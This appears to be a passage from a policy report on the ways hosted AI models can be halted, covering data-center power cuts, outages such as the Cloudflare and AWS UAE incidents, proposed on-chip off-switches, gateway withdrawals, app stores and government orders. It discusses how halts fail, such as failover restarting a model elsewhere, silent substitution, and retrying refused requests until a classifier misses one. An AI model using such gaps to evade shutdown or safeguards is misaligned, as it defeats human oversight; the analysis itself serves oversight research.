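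Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either restriction. He took this as a demand for a role in military decisions. Even if the Department had agreed to ask, Anthropic could only have refused permission, and would have had no technical means of stopping an operation that went ahead without it.

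The customer could keep sole control of the switch and promise in the contract to act on the developer's warnings within a fixed time, perhaps with regular drills and an independent inspector to check the result. This would protect a hospital or an army from a sudden shutdown and still give the developer a way to get a faulty model stopped. It should work well against defects and intruders, because both sides would want the halt. If the customer is misusing the model, the developer could rely on the promise much less, and the inspector would need enough access to discover that a halt was necessary and the authority to order it.

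## Data centers, power and network connections

A hosted model needs chips, electricity and a network connection. People with no access to the model's software, such as landlords, electricians and firefighters, can take any of these away. Their controls work quickly but indiscriminately. A breaker, for example, stops everything on its circuit, including other companies' work. The halted model may also restart in another building.

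### From one server to a whole site

A data center keeps its servers in tall cabinets called racks and groups the racks into rooms called halls. Sometimes one company owns everything, as Google does at many of its sites. Elsewhere, a building operator supplies the space, power and cooling, and a company such as CoreWeave owns the chips and rents them to a tenant, often an AI developer or a cloud company, which runs its software on them.

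| Control | What it cuts | Who can use it | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | One machine | Tenant or computing landlord, often remotely; building staff by hand | Copies of the model on other machines |
| Rack power | Every machine in one cabinet | Computing landlord or building operator | Other racks |
| Hall breakers | One room | Building operator | Other halls |
| Emergency power-off | One room or more, including battery power | Building staff or firefighters | Other halls and sites |
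| Site supply | Electricity from the grid | Utility, sometimes on the grid operator's orders | The whole site, on batteries and generators |
| Network link | Traffic over that link | Tenant, building operator or network carrier | The machines, and traffic over other links |

Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets staff turn the machine off remotely even if its main software has frozen. Turning off one server can stop a copy of a model from working if that copy runs across several servers, but failover normally starts another copy elsewhere.

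An emergency power-off button opens the breakers for a whole room at once to protect people from fire and electric shock. Pressing it erases the machines' working memory, which may include the only record of what an agent was doing, and bringing the room back online can take hours.

A utility usually can't stop a data center by cutting its supply. Batteries take over immediately and power the machines until diesel generators start, typically within a minute or so. The generators can run for days if fuel keeps arriving. Some AI sites also have gas turbines and depend even less on the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. A utility therefore has reason to avoid disconnecting a large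 site without warning.

Disconnecting a data center from the network makes new outside requests fail at once but leaves the machines on, so investigators can still examine what is in memory. This is often a better first step than cutting the power. But an agent can keep working if its loop and model both run inside the building. Large sites also buy connections from several carriers, so a single carrier can seldom isolate a site.

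### Why the building operator can't tell which model is running

A building operator can measure a rack's electricity use, its heat output and the amount of data passing through its cables. The operator normally has no login to the machines, and the data is encrypted. Tenants can also change what a machine runs without touching the hardware, so a server may answer requests for one model in the morning and another by lunchtime.

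Cloud companies and computing landlords know somewhat more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the records they already keep for billing and maintenance, such as chip type, hours of use, power draw and how the chips are connected. Under cooperative conditions, classifiers using this kind of data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the method against tenants who disguise their work. The classifiers can separate training from other computing, but halting a particular model would require telling it apart from other models, and two models of similar size answering similar requests would probably look much alike.

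Power readings alone are even weaker evidence, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as AI training. Power thresholds also go out of date. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. One of today's densest racks can draw nearly that much, so a single rack might now trigger an alarm set to detect a training run like BLOOM's.

An electrician therefore can't carry out an order to "turn off Fable 5" without more information. Someone with access to the control plane has to list the racks running the model, and the list may be wrong within minutes if software is still moving work around. If the tenant refuses to provide a list, the building operator can cut power to the tenant's entire space, which also stops every other model there. An official using the emergency authority over infrastructure that Perez proposes would face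 the same problem.

### Closing one site at a time

Closing one data center rarely halts a widely used model, because developers keep spare capacity elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a developer serves a model from eight sites of equal capacity, and peak demand would fill 5.6 of them. Each site has the weights and can answer any request, so the developer could lose any two sites and still meet that demand.

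With all eight sites open, each runs at 70% of capacity. After one closure the other seven run at 80%, and after two the remaining six run at about 93%. Answers may be slower, but every request still gets one. A third closure leaves five sites to do the work of 5.6:

(5.6 − 5) / 5.6 ≈ 0.107

The service is now about 11% short of peak demand. If *k* sites close, the remaining sites can meet (8 − *k*) / 5.6 of peak demand, up to 100%.

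| Sites closed | Peak demand still met |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 36% |
| 7 | 18% |
| 8 | 0% |

A single open site can serve nearly a fifth of peak demand. If demand falls by half at night, to 2.8 sites' capacity, the developer can lose five sites and still serve every user. It can also make up a shortfall by pausing training and using those chips to serve customers, or by serving paying customers first. Someone misusing the model through a paid account might then notice no interruption until the last sites closed.

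The example assumes that the developer wants to keep the model running. A developer that wants to stop it has faster methods than closing buildings. Physical closure is mainly useful when the developer won't act or has lost control of its software, and in those cases the control plane may keep restarting the model elsewhere. Whoever orders the closures then has to close every site, possibly in several countries, before the control plane can move the model.

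Real sites are less interchangeable than the eight in the example. They may have different chips, and a model may be installed at only some of them. Customers who must keep their data in one country can't use capacity abroad. For those customers, losing two or three nearby sites could halt the model completely.

### When a shared service fails

Losing one site can take a model down everywhere if no other site has a copy, which may be true of a new model or one with few users. Sites can also share a database, login system or network provider, and if it fails, users everywhere lose access even though most of the chips still work. Software faults in the control plane can have the same effect, as happened at OpenAI two weeks before a power failure took down ChatGPT.

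#### A power failure, December 2024

On December 26, 2024, a data center belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud providers lost power. OpenAI did not name the provider, but Tech Edition's *ChatGPT access was restored after an outage on Thursday afternoon* identified it as Microsoft. From 10:40 a.m., more than 90% of requests to ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and several programming interfaces failed. Most systems had recovered fully by 3:11 p.m., and ChatGPT by 6:20 p.m., seven hours and 40 minutes after the failures began.

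The power failure had disabled databases that these products needed. OpenAI kept copies in other regions, but only the cloud provider could switch a whole region's databases over, and it had to do so by hand. The two companies switched some of them, but full recovery came only when the provider restored the region.

OpenAI's text completions interface was unaffected throughout. ChatGPT users could have thought the models were down while other companies' software was still getting answers from OpenAI. An error page is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped.

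OpenAI promised to add its own layer between its applications and its cloud databases so that it could switch regions much faster. The change would shorten accidental outages and also make closing a single site a less effective way for anyone other than OpenAI to halt the service.

A login system can be just as critical. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes how, one November afternoon, maintenance disabled both database copies that handled look-ups for its main API service. That service authenticates users across all of OpenAI's systems, and the systems to one another. Requests failed for about three and a half hours, and at the worst point 75% of ChatGPT requests failed.

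#### The Cloudflare outage, November 2025

Many websites receive their traffic through Cloudflare, whose network filters it and passes it on to the sites' own servers. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) gives the company's account of its worst outage since 2019. The network began failing at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked normally by 17:06.

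A Cloudflare outage affected services including ChatGPT, Sora and, reportedly, Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Users lost the network route to the models, but the models and the buildings that housed them were unaffected.

The cause was a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's software accepted at most 200 entries and crashed when it received more. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes to keep up with attackers' changing tactics and sends it to its whole network, so the bad version spread everywhere.

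Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They were updating the database in stages, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence. Cloudflare stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24, three hours after the trouble began, and had a good one in place worldwide six minutes later. Diagnosis accounted for nearly all the delay. Users who had been locked out then tried to sign in at the same time and overloaded Cloudflare's customer control panel.

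Judging by the six minutes, a network company could probably cut off a customer worldwide very quickly. Cloudflare has dropped customers before, including the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. Kiwi Farms came back through other providers, and an AI developer could presumably do the same. A cut-off at Cloudflare would also not affect channels that don't pass through the developer's website, such as Claude on Bedrock, which has its own endpoints at AWS.

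### Firefighters and drones in the Gulf

A clear recent example of a physical shutoff occurred at an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. A drone strike started a fire there on March 1, 2026, at about 4:30 p.m. local time. The fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire, according to AWS's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The generators would have kept running if only the grid supply had been cut.

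AWS did not make that decision and could not reverse it. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*, AWS was reporting a "localized power issue" at 5:19 p.m. At 9:41 p.m., more than five hours after the strike, it described the fire and was still waiting for permission to restore power. Customers relying on the first notice might reasonably have expected a short outage.

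AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers that are meant to fail independently. The fire was in one of the UAE region's three zones. By the next day, AWS had confirmed that drones had directly hit two UAE facilities and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. AWS said the harm included structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

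Two of the three UAE zones were now badly impaired. The third was working normally, but some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two, according to a copy of AWS's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. The affected services included computing, storage, databases, and the console and command-line tools customers use to control their machines. A customer trying to shut something down in the region might have been unable to use those tools.

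AWS's Bahrain region kept operating after the March strike, and AWS began urging customers to move elsewhere. Most moved before the conflict disrupted a second zone in April and made the whole region unavailable. At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted.

AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to anything stored only in the UAE zone where the March 1 fire broke out, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The damage had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that customers permanently lost data in both countries. A customer who had kept the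 only copy of a fine-tuned model in one of those places would have lost it.

The strikes caused a long outage in the region but were a weak way to halt any model with copies elsewhere. On the second day, AWS told customers to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Amazon said of the Bahrain disruption that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. If a drone attack that destroys data centers doesn't stop customers who can move their work, an order to close one building probably won't either.

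### Disconnecting large users in Texas

Utilities can already disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout, and Texas is making it easier to disconnect data centers. During the February 2021 winter storm, the state's grid nearly collapsed, and utilities cut power to millions of homes. Data centers have since become a fast-growing source of electricity demand.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for large users of electricity, including data centers, factories and cryptocurrency mines. It usually applies to sites with a demand of at least 75 megawatts, though the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Seventy-five megawatts can power about 50,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

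Sites of this size that connect after December 31, 2025, must have equipment that allows their supply to be cut during a "firm load shed", the stage of an emergency at which ordinary customers lose power too. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, orders the load shed. The local utility carries it out and should coordinate with the customer where feasible. The requirement exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. It doesn't apply to sites that connected earlier or to parts of Texas on other grids, such as El Paso.

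ERCOT can also act earlier by having utilities tell large sites with substantial backup generation to start their generators or reduce their demand. A data center that starts its generators complies without stopping any model.

Under the law, ERCOT may act when the grid is short of electricity, whatever a data center is computing. The law would not help against misuse of a model when electricity is plentiful, so the term "kill switch", used in some news coverage, is misleading if the worry is a dangerous model. The law shows that a state can require a disconnection system before a site opens, when installing one is cheapest. Proposals for states to use such powers against AI systems raise separate legal questions.

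Cutting power to a whole region would be far more drastic. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts responses to a system that has escaped human control into three classes by severity. He puts shutting down networks and denying access to computing in the middle class. He reserves the highest class, which includes shutting off power, for preventing an existential disaster, because losing electricity could itself cause a catastrophe, for example by stopping life-support equipment.

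The ranking is sensible, and backup power strengthens the case for it. Because data centers have generators and most homes don't, a regional blackout would hurt residents long before it stopped a well-supplied site. Firefighters in the UAE went to one building and turned off its generators. Officials who know which building they need to stop should do the same before considering a regional blackout.

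### Off-switches inside the chips

All these controls depend on knowing where the chips are and being able to reach them. Several researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps approving their use. Such chips could halt a stolen model in a hidden data center, or one on an isolated network that the developer can't reach.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. A chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Authorization would work like this:

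1. A security block generates a nonce, a random number that it is extremely unlikely ever to repeat.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit, then adds to its usage allowance.
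5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

To halt the chip, the authorizer stops issuing licenses. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. The owner can't reuse an old license, because the next nonce will be different, and can't extract the secret key from the chip, because the chip doesn't contain it.

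The thousands of blocks are meant to defeat tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

#### How quickly the switch would work

A chip would keep running until its allowance ran out. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down legitimate users, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a fallback. As with expiring license files, a longer term makes the halt slower. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner who expected a cut-off could make it last about twice as long by running the chip at half speed.

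Turning the power off would remove that delay, because each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If the authorizer had stopped issuing licenses, even a brief power cut would leave the chips unusable. But after an ordinary blackout, every chip in the building would also need new licenses before it could work, possibly while the network was still down.

The switch would stop the chip, whatever it was running. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular weights or approved tasks, but the basic design is no better than a breaker at singling out one model. The authorizer's keys would also create new risks. A thief could use them to approve unlimited computing, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that relied on them would eventually stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to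 cooperate to sign.

#### What exists today

Nobody has built a chip with Petrie's security blocks. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari classes cutting off a cloud customer's account as a measure companies can use now.

Some of the parts needed to build such a lock into a chip already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can prove to an outside computer what software it has loaded. It also counts its own calculations, but Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults and the firmware can access them, so a determined owner might falsify the figures. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that licensing functions on a chip can work commercially, but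 not that the lock would withstand a government attacking the chip in a laboratory.

Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip systems for measuring computing would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If off-switches followed a similar schedule starting in late 2026, they would be sufficiently widespread between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in use would be unaffected, and their owners could keep running models on them.

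Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Many governments would refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority could disable, for the same reason that an army does not want a remote switch on its copy of Claude. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reassure some buyers, but it would slow the response to an emergency. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

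The design is worth developing for stolen and hidden chips, where the alternatives are poor, but it adds much less for a hosted model in a known data center. Petrie acknowledges that direct physical control of data centers is the most straightforward way to govern computing, and data centers already have breakers that can cut their power.

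## Distributors, app stores and business customers

A distributor usually knows which model each customer has requested but can't control the machines, whereas building staff can cut power to a machine without knowing which model it runs. The distributor can stop passing requests on, which blocks access through its own service but leaves other routes to the model open. App stores and business account administrators each control a smaller part of the route.

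| Party | What it can halt | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a coding tool | The model inside its own product | The same model in other tools |
| Gateway company | Requests that pass through its servers, whichever host they go to | Customers who call the developer or a cloud host directly |
| Maker of a phone app | The model in its own app, including installed copies | The same model in other apps |
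| App store | New installations and updates | Most installed copies, and websites |
| Business administrator | The model for staff using the company's account | Personal accounts |

### Coding tools

A coding tool such as Copilot or Cursor lets programmers use AI models in their code editor. The programmer picks a model from a menu and types a request. The tool adds relevant code and instructions, then typically sends everything to its maker's servers, which forward it to the model using the maker's own credential. The maker can halt a model for all these users by blocking requests to it on those servers, without anyone having to update the software on their computer.

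Central control is useful because the same tool can be available in many places. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, it offered the model in ten places, including several editors, a command-line program, its website and its phone app. On June 12 it suspended Fable 5 in all ten and left the other Claude models available.

Some tools also let programmers paste in an API key bought from the developer. The developer then bills them directly, whatever its contract with the tool's maker. A maker that wants to halt a model in its product has to block requests made with these keys too. If the developer cuts off the maker, programmers with their own keys may still be able to use the model.

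### How a gateway withdraws a model

Commercial gateways, which are separate from the gateways inside developers' own serving stacks, give customers a single address for models from many suppliers. A customer can switch models by changing the model name in the request. The gateway company may also have several hosts for the same model, so its software can try another if one fails.

Like failover inside a serving stack, that software may treat a deliberate halt as a breakdown. If a developer stopped a model on its own service but AWS kept running it on Bedrock, a gateway might send all the traffic to Bedrock, and customers might not notice that anything had happened. Withdrawing a model from a gateway therefore takes several steps, which LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, an entry in the company's public changelog, illustrates:

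1. The company deactivates the model's name on every route. LLM Gateway did this for both Anthropic's service and Bedrock.
2. Its servers reject requests for that name with a clear error. LLM Gateway used HTTP code 410, which means "gone", and a message that the model was no longer available.
3. Its routing software skips the model. Otherwise the software might still choose it for customers who had asked for any suitable model, or try it as a substitute when another model failed.
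4. Customers' requests go to another model, either because customers change the name themselves or because they have already given the gateway a list of substitutes.

LLM Gateway suggested switching to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said customers could do so without changing the rest of the request. The requests would work with either model, but answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be noticeably worse because it was more than a year old.

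LLM Gateway attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. It was probably responding to the events of June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide under a government order. If so, the explanation was misleading, and customers who thought LLM Gateway had a private dispute with Anthropic might have wasted time trying to buy the model elsewhere.

A gateway company has less control if it only supplies software that businesses run on their own machines, with their own keys. It can publish an update that drops a model, but each business decides whether to install it.

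### Silent substitution

Switching to another model when one refuses a request keeps a customer's software working, but it can also undo a narrow halt. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs an AI gateway that restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) warned customers that the model's updated safety classifiers might block some routine programming work, and advised them to list substitute models. If Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5, the gateway tries the substitutes in order, which in Zheng's example are Opus 4.8 and then Claude Sonnet 5.

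Retrying a blocked request on another model helps when the classifier has blocked a harmless request to fix a bug, but the gateway also does this after a correct refusal. If a customer's list includes another company's model with weak safeguards, the gateway retries every request that Anthropic blocks on that model. Anthropic also diverts some requests to a less capable model, but it chooses that model itself and can test the combination.

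The customer who wrote the list knows that the model can be replaced, but the people using the customer's software may not. Sometimes the supplier makes the change. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models on December 1, 2026. Customers' code would keep working, but the answers, speed and cost would change.

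OpenAI, by contrast, will not automatically reroute requests for GPT-5, o3 and several related models after their scheduled shutdown on December 11. It gave customers six months' notice. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests for the old names will fail. Customized versions stop on the same day. The errors will inconvenience customers who missed the notice, but those customers won't be switched to a new model without realizing it.

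Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples tested one model on 5,000 old accident reports before trusting it with new ones. If a supplier or gateway switches to another model without telling the insurer, those tests don't measure the model the insurer now uses. Its records may also name the wrong model, which would mislead anyone who later investigates a bad decision. Many services include the model's name in each answer, but software that never checks the name won't detect the change.

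Silent substitution also makes a halt hard to verify. An inspector who requests the halted model by name and gets a fluent answer can't tell whether the halt failed or another model replied. An error would show that the halt worked on that route.

Substitution can also fail because models accept different settings. GPT-5, for example, has a reasoning setting called "minimal" that its smaller successors lack, so a gateway that changes only the model name may replace one error with another. The price can also change. TecAdmin lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1, a fourfold increase that a customer should know about before software makes the switch.

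For a safety halt, the best default is to return an error that names the halted model, and to substitute another model only for customers who have chosen and tested one.

### Repeated retries

If the customer's software and the gateway both retry failed requests, the attempts multiply. Suppose an application tries each request three times, and for each attempt the gateway tries two hosts three times each. One request for a halted model then produces

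3 × 2 × 3 = 18

calls to the hosts. At 10,000 requests a minute, that is 180,000 calls. None reaches the model, but they all use the systems that receive requests and check credentials, and other models may depend on the same systems. A halt of one model could slow down the rest.

The usual way to limit repeated requests is for software to wait longer after each failure and give up after a few attempts. Returning a clear error is better. LLM Gateway's choice of code 410 ("gone") suits a halt because retry software commonly repeats requests after a timeout or an overloaded server, but not after a 410. The code also lets an agent's operator tell a withdrawn model from a breakdown. However, some software may treat "gone" as permanent and need a manual change when the model returns.

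Retrying after a safety refusal is riskier because a model can answer the same request differently each time, and a classifier that blocks nine versions of a harmful answer may miss the tenth. Software that keeps retrying until it gets an answer is, in effect, testing the classifier for gaps, even if its programmer only wanted to avoid error messages. Gateways should treat a refusal as final for that model.

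### The business customer's own switch

A business can halt a model for its own staff without persuading anyone else that the model is dangerous. For example, Fable 5 was off by default on Copilot's two plans for organizations, Business and Enterprise, so staff could use it only after an administrator enabled it. Individual subscribers, on the Pro+ and Max plans, had no administrator.

The extra step was added because of confidentiality concerns. Anthropic's 30-day data retention for Fable 5 also applied in Copilot, while Copilot's other Claude models ran without data retention. GitHub treated an organization that enabled the setting as having acknowledged this. According to Zheng, Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a filter that checks requests one at a time would miss it.

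A setting that is "off" by default has an advantage over every other control described so far, because it works without anyone having to notice a problem. Fable 5 was on the market for only three days in June before the suspension. If a company's administrator hadn't yet looked at the setting, no staff were using the model through the company's Copilot plan, so the company had no work there to move after the suspension.

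The switch covers only the organization's own Copilot plan. A programmer at the same company might have a personal Copilot plan, an account with Anthropic, or another coding tool that offers the same model. The company can limit such access by routing its AI traffic through one gateway and blocking other AI services on its network, but employees can still use the model on a phone. That gap may be serious if the company is worried about its secrets. It is smaller if the concern is an agent with access to the payment system, because the company also controls the credentials the agent needs.

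### When a developer cuts off a distributor

Developers can also halt a model in someone else's product by no longer supplying it. They may do this to protect their business rather than the public. In the two best-known cases, a competitor owned the distributor or was expected to.

#### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In mid-2025, news organizations reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. Anthropic soon cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.x models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to a statement it wrote before Cognition, another AI company, bought it (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025).

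The cut didn't extend to other companies that ran Claude for Windsurf, but they couldn't meet all the demand at such short notice, so Windsurf had to ration what was left. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Windsurf ended direct access for people on free plans and free trials. These users could still use the Claude 3.x models in Windsurf with their own API key, which Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* described as a big obstacle. They could also switch to Windsurf's own SWE-1 models or to GPT-4.1, which Windsurf was selling at a heavy discount.

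Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper about how AI developers treat the companies that build on their models, adds a motive that Kaplan didn't mention: Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it had reason to give Windsurf lower priority whoever owned it.

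By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had collapsed a few days earlier, and Cognition had agreed to buy the company instead. The timing suggests that OpenAI's involvement mattered more than the other two motives, since Claude Code was still competing with Windsurf in July. But Anthropic was also adding computing capacity, so the shortage may have been real.

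#### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor had more than ten times as much warning. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. That gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Cursor could choose an earlier date.

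OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI did so, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

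OpenAI kept its existing models available in Cursor during the notice period but refused to supply new ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. This split was sensible because the new model was more dangerous, with cyber capabilities that already worried OpenAI, and nobody's work depended on it yet. The long notice for existing models makes less sense if distillation was the main concern, because it would have given SpaceX 76 more days to collect the models' answers.

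A completed cutoff would have stopped Cursor from selling access to OpenAI's models, but its users would still have had several ways to use them in the editor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* lists a personal API key, access through Azure or Bedrock, and OpenAI's own add-ons for the editor. However, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026), several of Cursor's most convenient features need a model supplied through Cursor itself, so they wouldn't work with a personal key.

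The damage to Cursor would probably have been modest. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic promised to keep increasing the capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Truell still objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), customers in Cursor's position have little legal protection in Europe, because European rules on switching cloud providers only protect customers who choose to leave a supplier.

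The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12, and the French news report *OpenAI fait volte-face* (Clubic) says it set no new deadline. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on December 2, which keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Astra had been on Bedrock since September 8, so OpenAI's refusal kept it out of Cursor's own menu for about 12 weeks after that date, though a Cursor user with an AWS account may have been able to reach it sooner.

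OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections for the use of its models and their answers. It hasn't explained what they are, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI solved the problem it had described in August or decided the business was worth the risk. Clubic relays speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

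The two notice periods are a poor guide to how fast a developer could act in an emergency. A developer can revoke a distributor's key in minutes, and gives longer notice because of contract terms and courtesy. Long notice is fair to customers when the dispute is commercial, but it would be dangerous if a distributor were helping criminals use the model. A supply contract should therefore let the developer cut access immediately for specified safety reasons. It should also require the developer to state the reason in writing, so that the clause can't easily be used against a competitor.

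### Phone apps and app stores

An AI app on a phone usually sends each message to the app maker's servers, which run the model or call another company's. By changing what those servers do, the app maker can halt the model in every installed copy of the app. The phone's owner doesn't have to install anything, and the app maker doesn't need permission from Apple or Google.

Apple and Google control the stores from which most people install apps. If either company removes an app from its store, new users can't install it there and existing users stop receiving updates. Installed copies normally keep working because they connect directly to the app maker's servers. The service's website also keeps working, including in the phone's browser.

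Apple's removal of the game Fortnite from its App Store in August 2020 shows the usual pattern. Apple removed it after the game's maker, Epic Games, added a payment method that bypassed Apple's fees. People who already had the game on their iPhones could still play it, but they couldn't install the new season Epic released two weeks later or play with people who had it. An installed app that needs regular updates can therefore become less useful over time. An app for a hosted AI model does so more slowly, because the developer can replace the model on its servers without changing the app.

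In the short run, removing an app from a store affects few people if the app is already popular. Suppose an app has 20 million users and gains 50,000 a day. After a week, removal has kept out 350,000 people, less than 2% of the 20 million who can still open the app. Removal is much more effective in the first days after a launch, when most potential users haven't installed the app.

Stores can sometimes delete apps remotely from people's phones, as Google did with malicious Android apps in 2011. This power exists mainly to deal with software that harms the phone or steals from its owner, and using it against a popular chatbot would be a drastic step. Even then, the chatbot's website would still work, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store.

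An app store can remove an app in just one country, which is why regulators sometimes ask for removal. But it can't remove a single model from an app. If Apple removed GitHub's phone app because it offered Fable 5, new users couldn't get the app's other functions either, while programmers could still choose Fable 5 in their editors. Removal is therefore most useful when an app's maker won't cooperate. A cooperative maker can halt the model on its own servers, which also stops it from working in copies of the app that people have already installed.

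## Government orders and national blocks

A government usually has no access to the machines that run a hosted model, so to halt it, officials have to order someone else to act, such as the developer, a cloud host, an app store or internet providers. The scope of the halt depends largely on who receives the order. A developer can remove one model worldwide or switch off one feature in one country, while an internet provider can do little more than block a web address for its own customers.

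In the best-known cases so far, governments have used export, privacy or telecommunications laws, which they could apply quickly but which were poorly suited to the problem. Laws written for AI are better suited, but few governments have them, and nobody is known to have used one to halt a major frontier model.

| Power | Who receives the order | Trigger | What officials can require | Status in early December 2026 |
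|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The developer, and potentially its hosts and customers | National security | No access for foreign nationals | Used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large developers, and probably large hosts | A "covered incident" | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Bill in committee |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | The developer of a general-purpose model | "Necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force; no announced use |
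| Informatization act, Article 60 (South Korea) | Developers, providers and users | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown | In force; no known use |
| AI law, Article 12 (Vietnam) | Developers and providers | A serious incident | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment | In force since March 2026 |
| Generative AI measures, Article 21 (China) | The company providing the service | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Suspension of the service | In force since 2023 |

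### An export order against a hosted model

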